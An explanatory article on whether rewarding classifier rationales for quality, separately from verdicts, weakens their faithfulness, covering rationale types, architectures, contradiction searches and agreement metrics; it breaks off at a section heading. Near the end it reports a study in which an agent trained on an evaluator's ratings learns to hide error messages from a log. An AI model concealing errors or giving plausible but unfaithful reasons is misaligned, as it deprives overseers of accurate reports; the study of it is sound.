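# Does training a classifier's rationales for quality separately from its verdicts make them unfaithful?

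## Verdicts, rationales and what it means for a rationale to be faithful

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". This label is its *verdict*. Classifiers built on language models can also write out a reason for the label, called the *rationale*. Developers often train the verdict on correct labels and the rationale on ratings of how well it reads. A convincing rationale tends to rate well whether or not it reflects how the model reached its verdict, so the concern is that training on these ratings makes rationales less likely to reflect it.

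Suppose a social network user writes about a rival team's supporters, "Them Eastside fans finna cry all the way home." (*Finna* is African American English for "about to".) A moderation model labels the post hateful, with the rationale "The post demeans a group of people and takes pleasure in their distress." The post's hate score is 0.62, above the flagging threshold of 0.5. When an engineer replaces "finna" with "about to", the score falls to 0.41, low enough for the post to stay up. When she keeps "finna" but changes "cry" to "drive", the score falls to 0.15. Both the taunt and the dialect word therefore affect the verdict, but the rationale mentions only the taunt. A *cue* is a feature like "finna" that can affect the verdict and that a tester can remove or replace. A *counterfactual edit* is the small change that reveals the cue's effect.

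The post and its scores are invented, but real models show the same bias. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested a widely used toxicity model and found that it scored text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in Standard American English, and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) traces part of the problem to the training labels, noting that annotators who learned a tweet's likely dialect became less likely to call it offensive. It also points to HateCheck, a 2021 test suite that puts the same word in hateful and harmless sentences. All four models in the original HateCheck study misjudged most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs (slurs that the targeted group has taken up for itself), with accuracies of roughly 18% to 40%, though they classified harmless profanity almost perfectly.

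Some existing products resemble the example. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that take a written policy and some content and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. Developers can review that reasoning to understand the decision, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). OpenAI trained the internal tool that preceded these models by rewarding verdicts that agreed with human experts' judgments. It put no direct optimisation pressure on the released models' reasoning, and its *Technical Report* (2025) warns that this reasoning can contain invented material, including wording that conflicts with the supplied policy. The obvious next step for a developer who wants tidier reasons is to reward the reasons too.

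### Two kinds of rationale, and four things a rationale can get right

An *extractive* rationale consists of words from the input. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) gives the example of "great movie", highlighted in a film review to support the label "positive". For the Eastside post, an extractive rationale might be "cry all the way home".

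A *free-text* rationale is a written sentence, and it can supply knowledge that the input lacks. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) gives the example of a question about what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do. The answer is "have fun", and the rationale is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. Highlighting words in the question could not express that step. Because a free-text rationale is not limited to words from the input, it can also contain false statements, which highlighting cannot do.

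Readers tend to judge a rationale as a whole, as good or bad. Four separate properties hide in that judgment, and they come apart easily:

| Possible rationale for the Eastside post | Well written | True of the post | Supports "hateful" | Reports what drove the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The post uses degrading imagery to strip a religious minority of its dignity." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
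| "The post concerns the supporters of a rival team." | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "The post demeans a group of people and takes pleasure in their distress." | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
| "taunt at fans, plus 'finna', both push score up" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A rationale has *label consistency* if it supports the verdict it accompanies. The note about "finna" is label-consistent only in a weak sense. A reader could tell from it which label the model chose, but no content policy would accept a dialect word as grounds. Label consistency is necessary for a rationale to report what drove the verdict, since a reason for "not hateful" cannot explain the label "hateful". But it is not sufficient, because a rationale can support the verdict and still be made up, as the sentence about a religious minority is. Wiegreffe and colleagues give a reason to expect such cases: a large model trained both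 to label and to imitate human reasons could learn to do both well without using the same information for each.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned that many papers conflated plausibility and faithfulness, two terms already in use. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and researchers often measure it as agreement with reasons that humans gave. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. In the table, the first three columns contribute to plausibility, and only the last concerns faithfulness. A reader who has only the post and the rationale cannot fill in that last column.

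Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgments of quality. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides.

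An explanation can look odd and still be faithful. Resck and colleagues note that if a sentiment classifier relies on irrelevant words, an explanation showing those words is accurate but unconvincing. A rater who prefers reasons that sound right would rate it lower.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so it is always possible to find an input where the explanation doesn't match what the model does. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which tasks, and on which kinds of input. For example, the moderation model's rationale for the Eastside post is partly faithful, since the taunt did raise the score. The model's rationales could also be accurate for most posts in standard English but fail on posts in dialect, and an average over all posts would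 hide those failures.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) suggests that a model's written reasons can be only loosely connected to its verdicts. Chance and Chang audited eight language-model systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on 300 posts containing slurs that members of the targeted communities had annotated as reclaimed or derogatory. Adding definitions of the two uses to the prompt changed the vocabulary of the rationales for both labels. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most distinctive term in the reasons models gave for calling uses of the n-word *derogatory*. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. They did not test what caused each verdict, so they did not measure faithfulness, and they changed the prompt rather than the models' training. Still, a criterion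 that appears in the reasons for opposite labels is unlikely to be what separates them.

### Who relies on the reason

A moderator who only has to settle the Eastside post may not need a faithful rationale, because she can read the post, see the taunt, and decide for herself whether it breaks the rules. She does need one to decide how far to trust the model on the next thousand posts, and there a fluent rationale can mislead her. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), 2,400 people rated explanations from GPT-3, by now a very old model, and found them fluent, informative, persuasive and logically sound. The paper warns that this persuasiveness can lead people to misjudge whether content is hateful. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), however, found that moderators worked faster with structured explanations. That study deliberately avoided machine-generated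 explanations and used ones from an annotated dataset, corrected by hand, with wrong ones attached to only a tenth of the posts. It therefore shows that explanations which are mostly correct about the post can save moderators time, but it didn't test whether explanations were faithful to a model.

The post's author is worse off. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes content must give the user a statement of reasons that includes the grounds, facts and circumstances behind its decision. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool for understanding and potentially challenging moderation decisions. An author who learns that her post "demeans a group of people" can argue about the football banter but not about the word "finna", because nobody has told her that the word counted towards the decision.

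European data protection law comes closer to requiring faithfulness. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release, summarises a case in which a mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied". It added that it could be appropriate to tell him how far different personal data would have changed the result, which amounts to describing a counterfactual edit. The case concerned credit scoring, not moderation, but the word "actually" rules out a rationale that is merely plausible.

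An auditor may see only the reasons. Online platforms must send their statements to a public database, which does not hold the posts themselves. Someone who searched it for signs of dialect bias in the moderation model would find thousands of statements about demeaning language and none about dialect. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the general problem with a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the attached explanation describes the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation because, unlike an obviously bad one, it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

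### How developers train a rationale

*Supervised fine-tuning* is usually the first step. The developer collects inputs and the outputs the model should produce for them, then adjusts the model's weights to make those outputs more probable. For the moderation model, the outputs are labels from human moderators and, where the budget allows, human-written reasons like those in e-SNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs with explanations.

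Comparing two outputs is often easier for people than writing a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe. So the developer shows raters two outputs for the same input, asks which is better, and trains a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each output a single number, r. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

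P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead means 73%, and a two-point lead means 88%. A score for the text of the rationale is a *quality reward*. This reward can also come directly from human ratings or from a comparison with reference reasons.

One way the developer can use the reward model is *best-of-N* selection, which doesn't change the generating model's weights. The model generates N outputs, say 16, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a larger N helps only if the reward model can separate good answers from bad ones.

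*Reinforcement learning* changes the model's weights. The model generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer.

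*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reinforcement learning loop. It needs only pairs of outputs, one chosen and one rejected. For each output, DPO takes the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model. Training raises this ratio for the chosen output relative to the rejected one, giving most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The pairs can come from people or from a reward model. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, sampled ten responses to each prompt and used the highest- and lowest-scoring as the pair. *Preference tuning* covers both DPO and reinforcement learning on preferences. Ferreira and colleagues stress that the reward model ordinarily receives only text, so its score does not take into account how the classifier reached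 its verdict.

### Decoupling is a change

Rationales may have been unfaithful before any quality reward was applied, so none of this shows that the reward makes them less faithful. Ferreira and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model multiple-choice algebra problems with the solution in the prompt and an instruction not to use it. Before they did any preference tuning, the model scored 18.1 percentage points higher with the right solution in the prompt than with an unrelated one, but the share of explanations that acknowledged using the solutions differed by 1.6 points between the two conditions. Anyone who had tested only a tuned model would have blamed the tuning for this gap.

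*Decoupling* therefore means that training reduces the match between the features a rationale cites and the features that drive the verdict. Measuring it requires saved copies of the model (checkpoints) from before and after tuning. Suppose that swapping out a dialect word flips the moderation model's verdict on 100 test posts, and the rationale cites dialect for 30 of them. After tuning on quality ratings, the same 100 verdicts flip, but the rationale cites dialect for only 10. The match has fallen from 30% to 10%. If the match had also been 10% before tuning, the final model would be just as unfaithful, but no decoupling would have occurred.

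The match can also fall because the verdicts change. Tuning might leave the rationales as they were but make the verdicts depend more on dialect, so that 200 verdicts flip while the rationales still cite dialect for only 30 posts. The match would then fall from 30% to 15%, but a reader who compared only the two sets of rationales would see no difference. Best-of-N involves no second checkpoint, so the comparison is between the same model's outputs with and without selection. It shows which way the reward shifts the outputs before any weights change.

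A measured fall in faithfulness does not by itself show that the quality reward caused it, because further training of any kind can shift what a model relies on. The cleanest comparison uses two runs with the same starting weights, labels and amount of training, and includes the quality reward in only one.

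## How the rationale is connected to the verdict

Tuning the rationale on a quality reward can change the verdicts as well. Whether it does depends on which part of the system receives which text, and on whether the parts share weights. Hase and colleagues compared four combinations of these choices in 2020. A builder has five main designs to choose from:

| Design | What can affect the verdict | What tuning the rationale can change |
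|---|---|---|
| Rationale first, verdict from the rationale alone | The rationale | Both, because new wording can flip the verdict |
| Rationale first, verdict from input and rationale | The input and the rationale | Both, as far as the verdict model uses the rationale |
| Verdict first, rationale after it | The input | The rationale only, unless the two parts share weights |
| One shared model for both | The input, and the rationale if it comes first | Both, through the shared weights |
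| Separate explainer for a frozen classifier | The input | The rationale only |

### What each design guarantees

In a *pipeline*, one model reads the post and writes a rationale, and a second model outputs the verdict from the rationale alone. The post can therefore affect the verdict only through the rationale. Classifiers that select a few input words and predict from those words apply the same idea to extractive rationales. Tuning the first model for better prose will probably change some verdicts, even if the second model's weights stay fixed, because the second model will read different rationales.

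A pipeline guarantees faithfulness only in its second step, from rationale to verdict. Researchers often call pipelines faithful by construction, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a thesis on models that handle images and text, credits the design with increasing faithfulness. Suppose, however, that the first model writes "The post is banter between fans" when the Eastside post contains "about to", and "The post demeans a group of people" when it contains "finna". The second model labels the first sentence "not hateful" and the second "hateful". Each rationale determines its verdict, but neither mentions the dialect word that determined which rationale the first model wrote. Wiegreffe and colleagues raise the related problem that a reason has to be a reason for something, so the first model must implicitly predict a label before it writes. Kumar and Talukdar's *NILE* (2020) deals with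 this by generating an explanation for every possible label before choosing one.

The second design gives the verdict model both the rationale and the original input. The verdict model can then use the input to fill in whatever the rationale leaves out, but it can also ignore the rationale and base its verdict directly on "finna". The same is true of a language model that writes out its reasons before answering, since it still has access to the question when it produces the answer.

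If the verdict comes first, the wording of the rationale cannot affect it. The rationale can take the verdict into account, but nothing forces it to. Veerubhotla, Poddar and colleagues (2023), in *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, tested this on T5, a language model they trained to output a label and then an explanation. They replaced the label with each of the alternatives and let the model write an explanation for each. On average over three datasets, the explanations all differed for only 72.6% of inputs. For the rest, at least two labels received exactly the same explanation, which therefore gave no reason to prefer one label to the other. A separate explanation model wrote distinct explanations for 93.7% of inputs. It received the label as part of its input, and its training penalised confident writing when the label was missing. The penalty makes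 the rationale depend on the label, but not on whatever led to the label.

When a single model gives the verdict before the rationale, the wording of the rationale can't affect that verdict, but training the rationale can affect later verdicts because both outputs come from the same weights. Wiegreffe and colleagues called this the most common design for free-text rationales, and a chat model that gives a label followed by a reason also works this way. Even if a developer applies the quality reward only to the words of the rationale, training can still change how the model classifies posts.

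A developer can also freeze a finished classifier and train a separate model to explain its verdicts. Training the explainer can't change the verdicts, so any decoupling must come from the rationales. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that faithful explanation requires this kind of separation, and notes that asking a language model to explain itself can make its predictions worse. The drawback is that the explainer learns about the classifier only through its training. If that training consists of human ratings, the explainer could learn to write the sentence about demeaning language for every flagged post.

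Better training data can help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers replaced part of a model's internal activity with activity from another input, recorded whether the output changed, and trained explainers to predict the result. Untrained explainers mostly guessed at random. Training improved all of them, and the best explainer of the model Qwen3-8B was Qwen3-8B itself. A developer who wants a separate explainer may therefore do best to start from a copy of the classifier.

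### Explaining before or after the verdict

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built both a verdict-first and a rationale-first system on the same data. They started from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). For example, "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed."

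Crowdworkers received each pair with its label and explained why the label was right. They first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation using at least half of those words and some others. They had to highlight words in both sentences for contradictions, at least one word in the premise for entailment, and only words in the hypothesis for neutral pairs. They were asked to write explanations that made sense on their own, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation or test pair has three.

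Automatic checks rejected very short entries and copies of the premise or hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues also searched for empty formulas, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and collected new explanations to replace the 11% that matched. When they graded a sample of 1,000, the error rate was still 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment. The workers were justifying labels they had been given, so a model that imitates them learns to justify its labels regardless of why it chose them.

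SNLI also contains shortcuts, such as the word "sleeping", which appears mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premise. In an earlier study, a model that read only the hypothesis got 67% of the labels right. Camburu and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model to write explanations and graded the first 100, with partial credit for incomplete ones. The explanations earned about 7 points out of 100, while a matching model trained to predict labels got 66 of the same 100 examples right. They concluded that shortcuts help much less with explanations than with labels. A single model could therefore base its label on a word like "sleeping" and its explanation on the meaning of both sentences.

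Their verdict-first system encodes the two sentences as one list of numbers. A classifier predicts the label from that list, and a text generator uses the same list, plus the predicted label, to write the explanation. Training minimised a weighted sum of two errors,

L = αL(label) + (1 − α)L(explanation),

with α = 0.6. Both errors adjust the shared encoder, so training on explanations can also affect the labels. In the rationale-first system, one network writes an explanation without receiving a label, and a separately trained network predicts the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues also tried a version with attention, a mechanism that lets the generator focus on particular input words.

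| System | Label accuracy | Explanations graded correct |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | None written |
| Verdict first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Rationale first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Rationale first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |

Adding explanations to the verdict-first system barely reduced its accuracy, but only about a third of the explanations were correct, even among cases with the right label. The rationale-first systems lost over two points of accuracy but produced better explanations. The order may not fully explain these differences, because Camburu and colleagues chose the verdict-first system's settings for label accuracy alone and the rationale-first systems' settings for how well they predicted human explanations. The explanation grades are also based on just 100 examples from one training run of each system.

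Camburu and colleagues took the result as a reason to be more confident that the rationale-first system gets labels right for the right reasons. There is some doubt about this because the label network, which identified the correct label from human explanations alone 96.83% of the time, may have done so partly from their form. For example, "Just because … doesn't mean …" suggests "neutral" whatever fills the gaps. A rationale can therefore determine the verdict through its phrasing while its content hardly matters.

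The experiment also shows that comparing rationales with reference reasons can fail badly as a quality reward. Most of the verdict-first system's explanations were wrong, yet they scored 22.40 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, against two human references. A third human explanation scored almost the same, 22.51.

### Searching for contradictory explanations

If a model gives contradictory reasons about the same scene, something has gone wrong in the reasons or in the decisions. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for such contradictions in the rationale-first system with attention. They first trained a reverse model, which takes a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis that fits them. The search then had four steps:

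1. Take an explanation that the system gave for a test pair and turn it into statements that contradict it. One method deletes "not". Another moves the content into a template typical of a different label, so that "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
2. Give the reverse model each contradictory statement with the original premise, to obtain a new hypothesis.
3. Run the system on the original premise and the new hypothesis.
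4. Record a contradiction if the new explanation exactly matches one of the statements from step 1.

The search started from 9,824 test instances and found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, of which 540 were distinct. In a check of 100 of these, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases. In one, the premise described a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the system answered "entailment" and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it answered "contradiction" because "Snowboarding is not done outside."

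Contradictory explanations do not prove unfaithfulness. Camburu and colleagues point out that a model might detect a dog in an image when asked one question and miss it when asked another, in which case "there is a dog" and "there is no dog" would both report what the model had found. The snowboarding system is an example, because its label network takes only the explanation as input. The false sentence did produce the verdict "contradiction", so the decision was faulty as well as the text. A verdict-first system could have written the same two sentences after sound decisions. The researchers also looked for contradictions by hand in three separate attempts and found none, so an auditor who reads a sample of rationales could easily miss them.

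*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) speeds up the search for contradictions with ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts and word relations. The method adds or removes "not", swaps adjectives and adverbs for their opposites, and replaces a final noun with an unrelated one. Against a T5 model trained to give labels and explanations, it found contradictions for 12.88% of the e-SNLI test instances in 40 minutes, compared with 2.19% in ten days for the older method.

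Higher ratings from people did not reliably mean more consistent explanations. On commonsense questions, people rated the T5 model's explanations 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 and those of an older system, CAGE, 0.43, but the search found contradictions for more instances with T5 (0.95%) than with CAGE (0.42%). On e-SNLI, the better-rated system was also more consistent. NILE scored 0.80 and produced contradictions for 3.13% of instances, while T5 scored 0.76 and produced them for 12.88%.

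Jang and colleagues reduced the contradictions by adding relevant facts to the input. The T5 model had generated one explanation that a dirt bike is a motorbike and another that it is not. When the input included the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, both explanations were correct, and the model's wrong verdict changed from "contradiction" to "entailment". Because the fact was in the input, it could correct both the verdict and the rationale. The overall improvement was modest, with NILE's contradiction rate falling from 3.13% to 2.42%. About a fifth of the contradictions that remained in the modified systems were new.

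### When the rationale alone is not enough

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared pipelines with shared models on e-SNLI and on CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with human explanations. Version 1.0 of CoS-E offers three answers per question, and version 1.11 offers five. They used T5 models with 220 million parameters, tiny by today's standards. To see how clearly rationales pointed to the correct label, they trained a reader model to predict labels from human rationales and then gave it generated ones:

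| Source of the rationales | e-SNLI | CoS-E 1.0 | CoS-E 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Shared model | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
| Pipeline | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |

Rationales from the shared model indicated the correct label more often than the pipeline's did, by 1.4 points on e-SNLI and about 8 points on CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the gap to training, because the shared model learns from both labels and rationales, while the pipeline's first model never receives a label. These figures measure agreement with the correct label, so they do not show that the shared model's rationales matched its own verdicts more closely or explained them.

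The pipeline also loses accuracy when the rationales are good. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained another model that received the input along with the human rationale. Its accuracy was higher than that of the rationale-only model by 1.05 points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on CoS-E 1.0 and 12.21 on CoS-E 1.11. The hamburger rationale, for example, complements a question, so a model that receives only the rationale lacks part of the problem. The gap on e-SNLI is probably small because annotators were instructed to write explanations that stand alone.

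Shared models can lose accuracy too. On e-SNLI, learning to explain lowered T5's label accuracy by only 0.14 points, which agrees with Camburu and colleagues' result, but on the two versions of CoS-E it lowered accuracy by 4.32 and 6.14 points. Getting a pipeline's guarantee usually lowers accuracy even more on tasks where the reason depends on the question, so most builders accept a shared model and then need some way to check whether its rationale and verdict are connected.

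### Two tests of association

Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed two such tests. Both require a score for the rationale, so the researchers trained one reader to predict the correct label from the input alone and another to predict it from the input plus a rationale. The score is the second reader's accuracy minus the first's. On e-SNLI, human rationales scored +7.77 points, while the shared model's scored −0.86, meaning that adding them slightly lowered accuracy. A low score can come from either a badly written rationale or a clear one that supports a wrong label.

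*Robustness equivalence* is a test of whether noise disrupts verdicts and rationales at the same noise level. A language model represents each input token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. The tester adds random noise with mean zero and variance σ² to every embedding, runs the model to get a verdict and rationale, and repeats this with more noise. At each level, the tester records how many verdicts have changed and how far the rationale score has fallen. If one output stays stable while the other breaks down, the processes that produce them cannot be strongly linked.

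On CoS-E 1.0, both outputs were fairly stable up to a variance of 15 and had broken down by 20. On the hamburger question, the model kept answering "have fun" with a sensible reason up to 15, but at 20 it produced fragments of the question, along with the explanation "a hamburger is a hamburger". Wiegreffe and colleagues found similar patterns on the other datasets and concluded that the model passed the test.

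That is weak evidence of a link, because at this level of noise the model could no longer write normal text. Two unconnected models built from the same T5 would probably fail at about the same noise level. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found a similar problem in a newer model, Gemma-2 2B. On a task with two possible answers, noise made the model rate both as about equally likely, as if it could no longer do the task. Replacing a few words instead switched which answer it rated more likely. Editing words is therefore a more informative test than adding noise.

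*Feature importance agreement* asks whether the input tokens that matter for the verdict also matter for the rationale. The importance of token *i* is

a(i) = Σₖ ‖∇ᵢ lₖ‖₁,

where lₖ is the model's raw score for the *k*th token of its output and ∇ᵢ lₖ measures how that score responds to a tiny change in the embedding of input token *i*. The bars mean adding up the absolute values. Summing over the tokens of the verdict gives one ranking of the input, and summing over those of the rationale gives another. The test then uses a method called *remove and retrain*:

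1. Mask the 10% of tokens that matter most for the verdict, in both the training and the test data.
2. Retrain the model on the masked data, so that it has a chance to adapt to the gaps.
3. Measure the rationale score, and compare it with that of a model retrained with random tokens masked.
4. Repeat with 20% and 30% of tokens masked.
5. Do the same in the other direction, masking the tokens that matter most for the rationale and measuring verdict accuracy.

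To validate the rankings, Wiegreffe and colleagues first confirmed that masking the tokens ranked highest for the verdict hurt verdicts more than random masking did. Masking the tokens ranked highest for the rationale also hurt verdicts more than random masking, though less than masking the verdict's own top tokens. Likewise, masking the verdict's top tokens hurt rationales more than random masking did, and the effects in both directions appeared on all the datasets. The test was lenient, however, because a clear difference from random masking in one direction was enough to count as agreement in that direction. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, suggest that the model may have passed because of loosely defined thresholds and poorly justified settings.

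Passing these tests, even by a strict standard, would not show that a rationale is faithful. Suppose that "finna" raises the moderation model's hate score and also makes its rationale harsher, so that "teases" becomes "demeans". The test finds agreement because the same token matters for both outputs, but the rationale never mentions dialect. The tests measure what influences the rationale, but not whether it reports what influenced the verdict, as a faithful rationale must. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the two properties tested as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

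Their T5 models had also learned to imitate human rationales, with no preference tuning. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show whether rewarding rationales for quality would weaken the link between rationale and verdict.

### Repeating the tests on a tuned model

To find out, a developer would run both tests on checkpoints from before and after preference tuning, and on a control run trained without the quality reward. For robustness equivalence, she would add identical noise to the same posts, increasing it in small steps. Suppose that before tuning, half the verdicts flip at a noise variance of 12, and the rationales begin to support the other label at about the same level. If half the verdicts still flip at 12 after tuning, but the rationales keep repeating a polished sentence about demeaning language until the variance reaches 18, that would be a sign that the rationales have decoupled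 from the verdicts.

She should score every checkpoint with the same reader models, because readers retrained on the tuned rationales might learn to exploit new giveaway phrases. She also needs repeated runs without added noise. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, and that removing a single comma can change its answer.

Feature importance agreement takes much more compute to repeat. Each checkpoint requires nine retrained models, one for each combination of three masking levels and three ways of choosing tokens (by importance for the verdict, by importance for the rationale, or at random). Retraining the tuned model must repeat its whole training, including the quality reward, because a model retrained only on labelled examples would lack the tuning the developer wanted to study.

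### Measuring agreement in larger models

Later researchers compared importance scores directly, without retraining. Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values, which compare outputs with different combinations of input tokens left out to estimate how much each token adds to the probability of an output. CC-SHAP calculates these values for the answer and for the explanation, then takes the cosine similarity of the two lists. The result ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the tokens contribute in the same proportions to both.

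Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP to 11 models, all now several generations old, with 100 examples per task. On e-SNLI, the chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.13 and the base version scored −0.11. Mistral 7B's chat version also scored higher than its base version (0.18 against −0.08), but Falcon 40B's chat version scored lower (0.01 against 0.10). Llama 2's chat version was preference-tuned, so such tuning does not always reduce agreement between rationale and verdict. But that tuning rewarded whole responses to all kinds of requests, and the comparison cannot separate its effect from the effect of the accompanying instruction training. Parcalabescu and Frank also stress that CC-SHAP measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness, since different internal processes could respond to the same tokens.

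Yeo and colleagues used *activation patching* to measure how much each part of a model's internal activity affected its answer and its explanation. They replaced words in the input so that the answer changed, then restored the original activity at one token and one layer at a time. The more a restored piece raised the probability of the original output, the more it mattered. They mapped these effects for the answer and for the explanation, then compared the two maps by cosine similarity. On CoS-E, the maps agreed more in the chat versions of Gemma-2 than in the base versions at all three sizes, with similarity rising from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 9-billion-parameter model and from 0.34 to 0.37 for the 27-billion one. But CC-SHAP on the same task fell from 0.40 to 0.15 for the 27-billion model. The base models also received three worked examples in the prompt while the chat models received none,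 so tuning was not the only difference.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger dataset, with over 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations from two Llama 3 models. It measured each token's importance with two methods. LIME hides random parts of the input and fits a simple model to the effects, while Layer Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one. The agreement score was the rank correlation between tokens' importance for the answer and their importance for the explanation, multiplied by 100. Of the five explanations sampled for each question, the same one scored highest under both methods only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. A developer who sees agreement fall after tuning should therefore check whether it also falls under another method.

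The same study shows that training on explanations alone can affect a shared model's answers. Admoni and colleagues ran DPO on pairs of explanations, preferring the one with higher agreement. On a set of commonsense questions, the smaller model's score under LIME was 22.5 before tuning. The score was 22.7 when the tuned model explained the original model's answers and 24.7 when it explained its own. Most of the gain thus depended on a change in how the model answered.

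Admoni and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they fine-tuned the larger model to imitate only the preferred explanations. Its agreement score fell from 18.2 to 10.7. The score still fell to 11.4 when the original model gave the answers and the fine-tuned model wrote the explanations, so most of the loss came from the explanations. The training examples were the model's own explanations, selected for high agreement, and there was no quality reward. Training on the text of rationales can apparently weaken their link to the verdict even when every example was chosen because that link was strong.

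## What a rationale reward can and cannot see

A model that writes a verdict v and a rationale r for an input x gives every combination of the two some probability, P(r, v | x). This probability always splits into two factors:

P(r, v | x) = P(v | x) × P(r | x, v)

The first factor is the probability of the verdict, and the second is the probability of the rationale given that verdict. Veerubhotla and colleagues trained a separate model for each factor, but the equation also holds for a single model, whichever part it writes first. Training on labels can improve the first factor, and training on quality ratings can improve the second, even if no step compares the rationale with what caused the verdict.

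### The missing term

A label reward gives one point if v matches the correct label v* and nothing otherwise. Its average is P(v* | x), which doesn't depend on how the model divides its probability among rationales. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about generative judges, which are models that compare two responses, write reasons and name the better one. Two judges with the same accuracy earn the same average label reward, however different their reasons. Likewise, two moderation models could label the Eastside post "hateful" equally often, one always citing the taunt and the other an imaginary threat.

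A rater who compares two rationales for the same verdict is judging the second factor. She has the post, the label and the two texts. To tell which text is faithful, she would also need to know what moved the verdict, for example the difference

P(hateful | x) − P(hateful | x′),

where x′ is the post with "about to" in place of "finna". Neither reward contains this difference. Jacovi and Goldberg draw the consequence for training: people who can't recognise a faithful explanation can't provide labels for faithfulness either.

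A label reward can affect the difference indirectly. If the training data include both versions of the post, each labelled "not hateful", the model loses reward when "finna" changes its verdict. Enough such pairs should weaken the dialect bias by changing the verdicts, but they wouldn't directly train the rationales to mention any bias that remains.

Merging the two rewards into one doesn't help, because a weighted sum of a label score and a text score still depends only on the input, the verdict, the rationale and the correct label. The reward lacks information about how the classifier reached its verdict, whether or not the developer trains the two parts separately.

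*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the general problem of evaluators who see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent runs commands in a terminal and an evaluator rates it from a log file. The agent can redirect error messages so they never reach the log. If the evaluator thinks this is unlikely enough, training on her ratings teaches the agent to hide errors. Someone rating a rationale is in a similar position, because her only account of the decision is the one the model wrote.

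### What DPO does to the verdict

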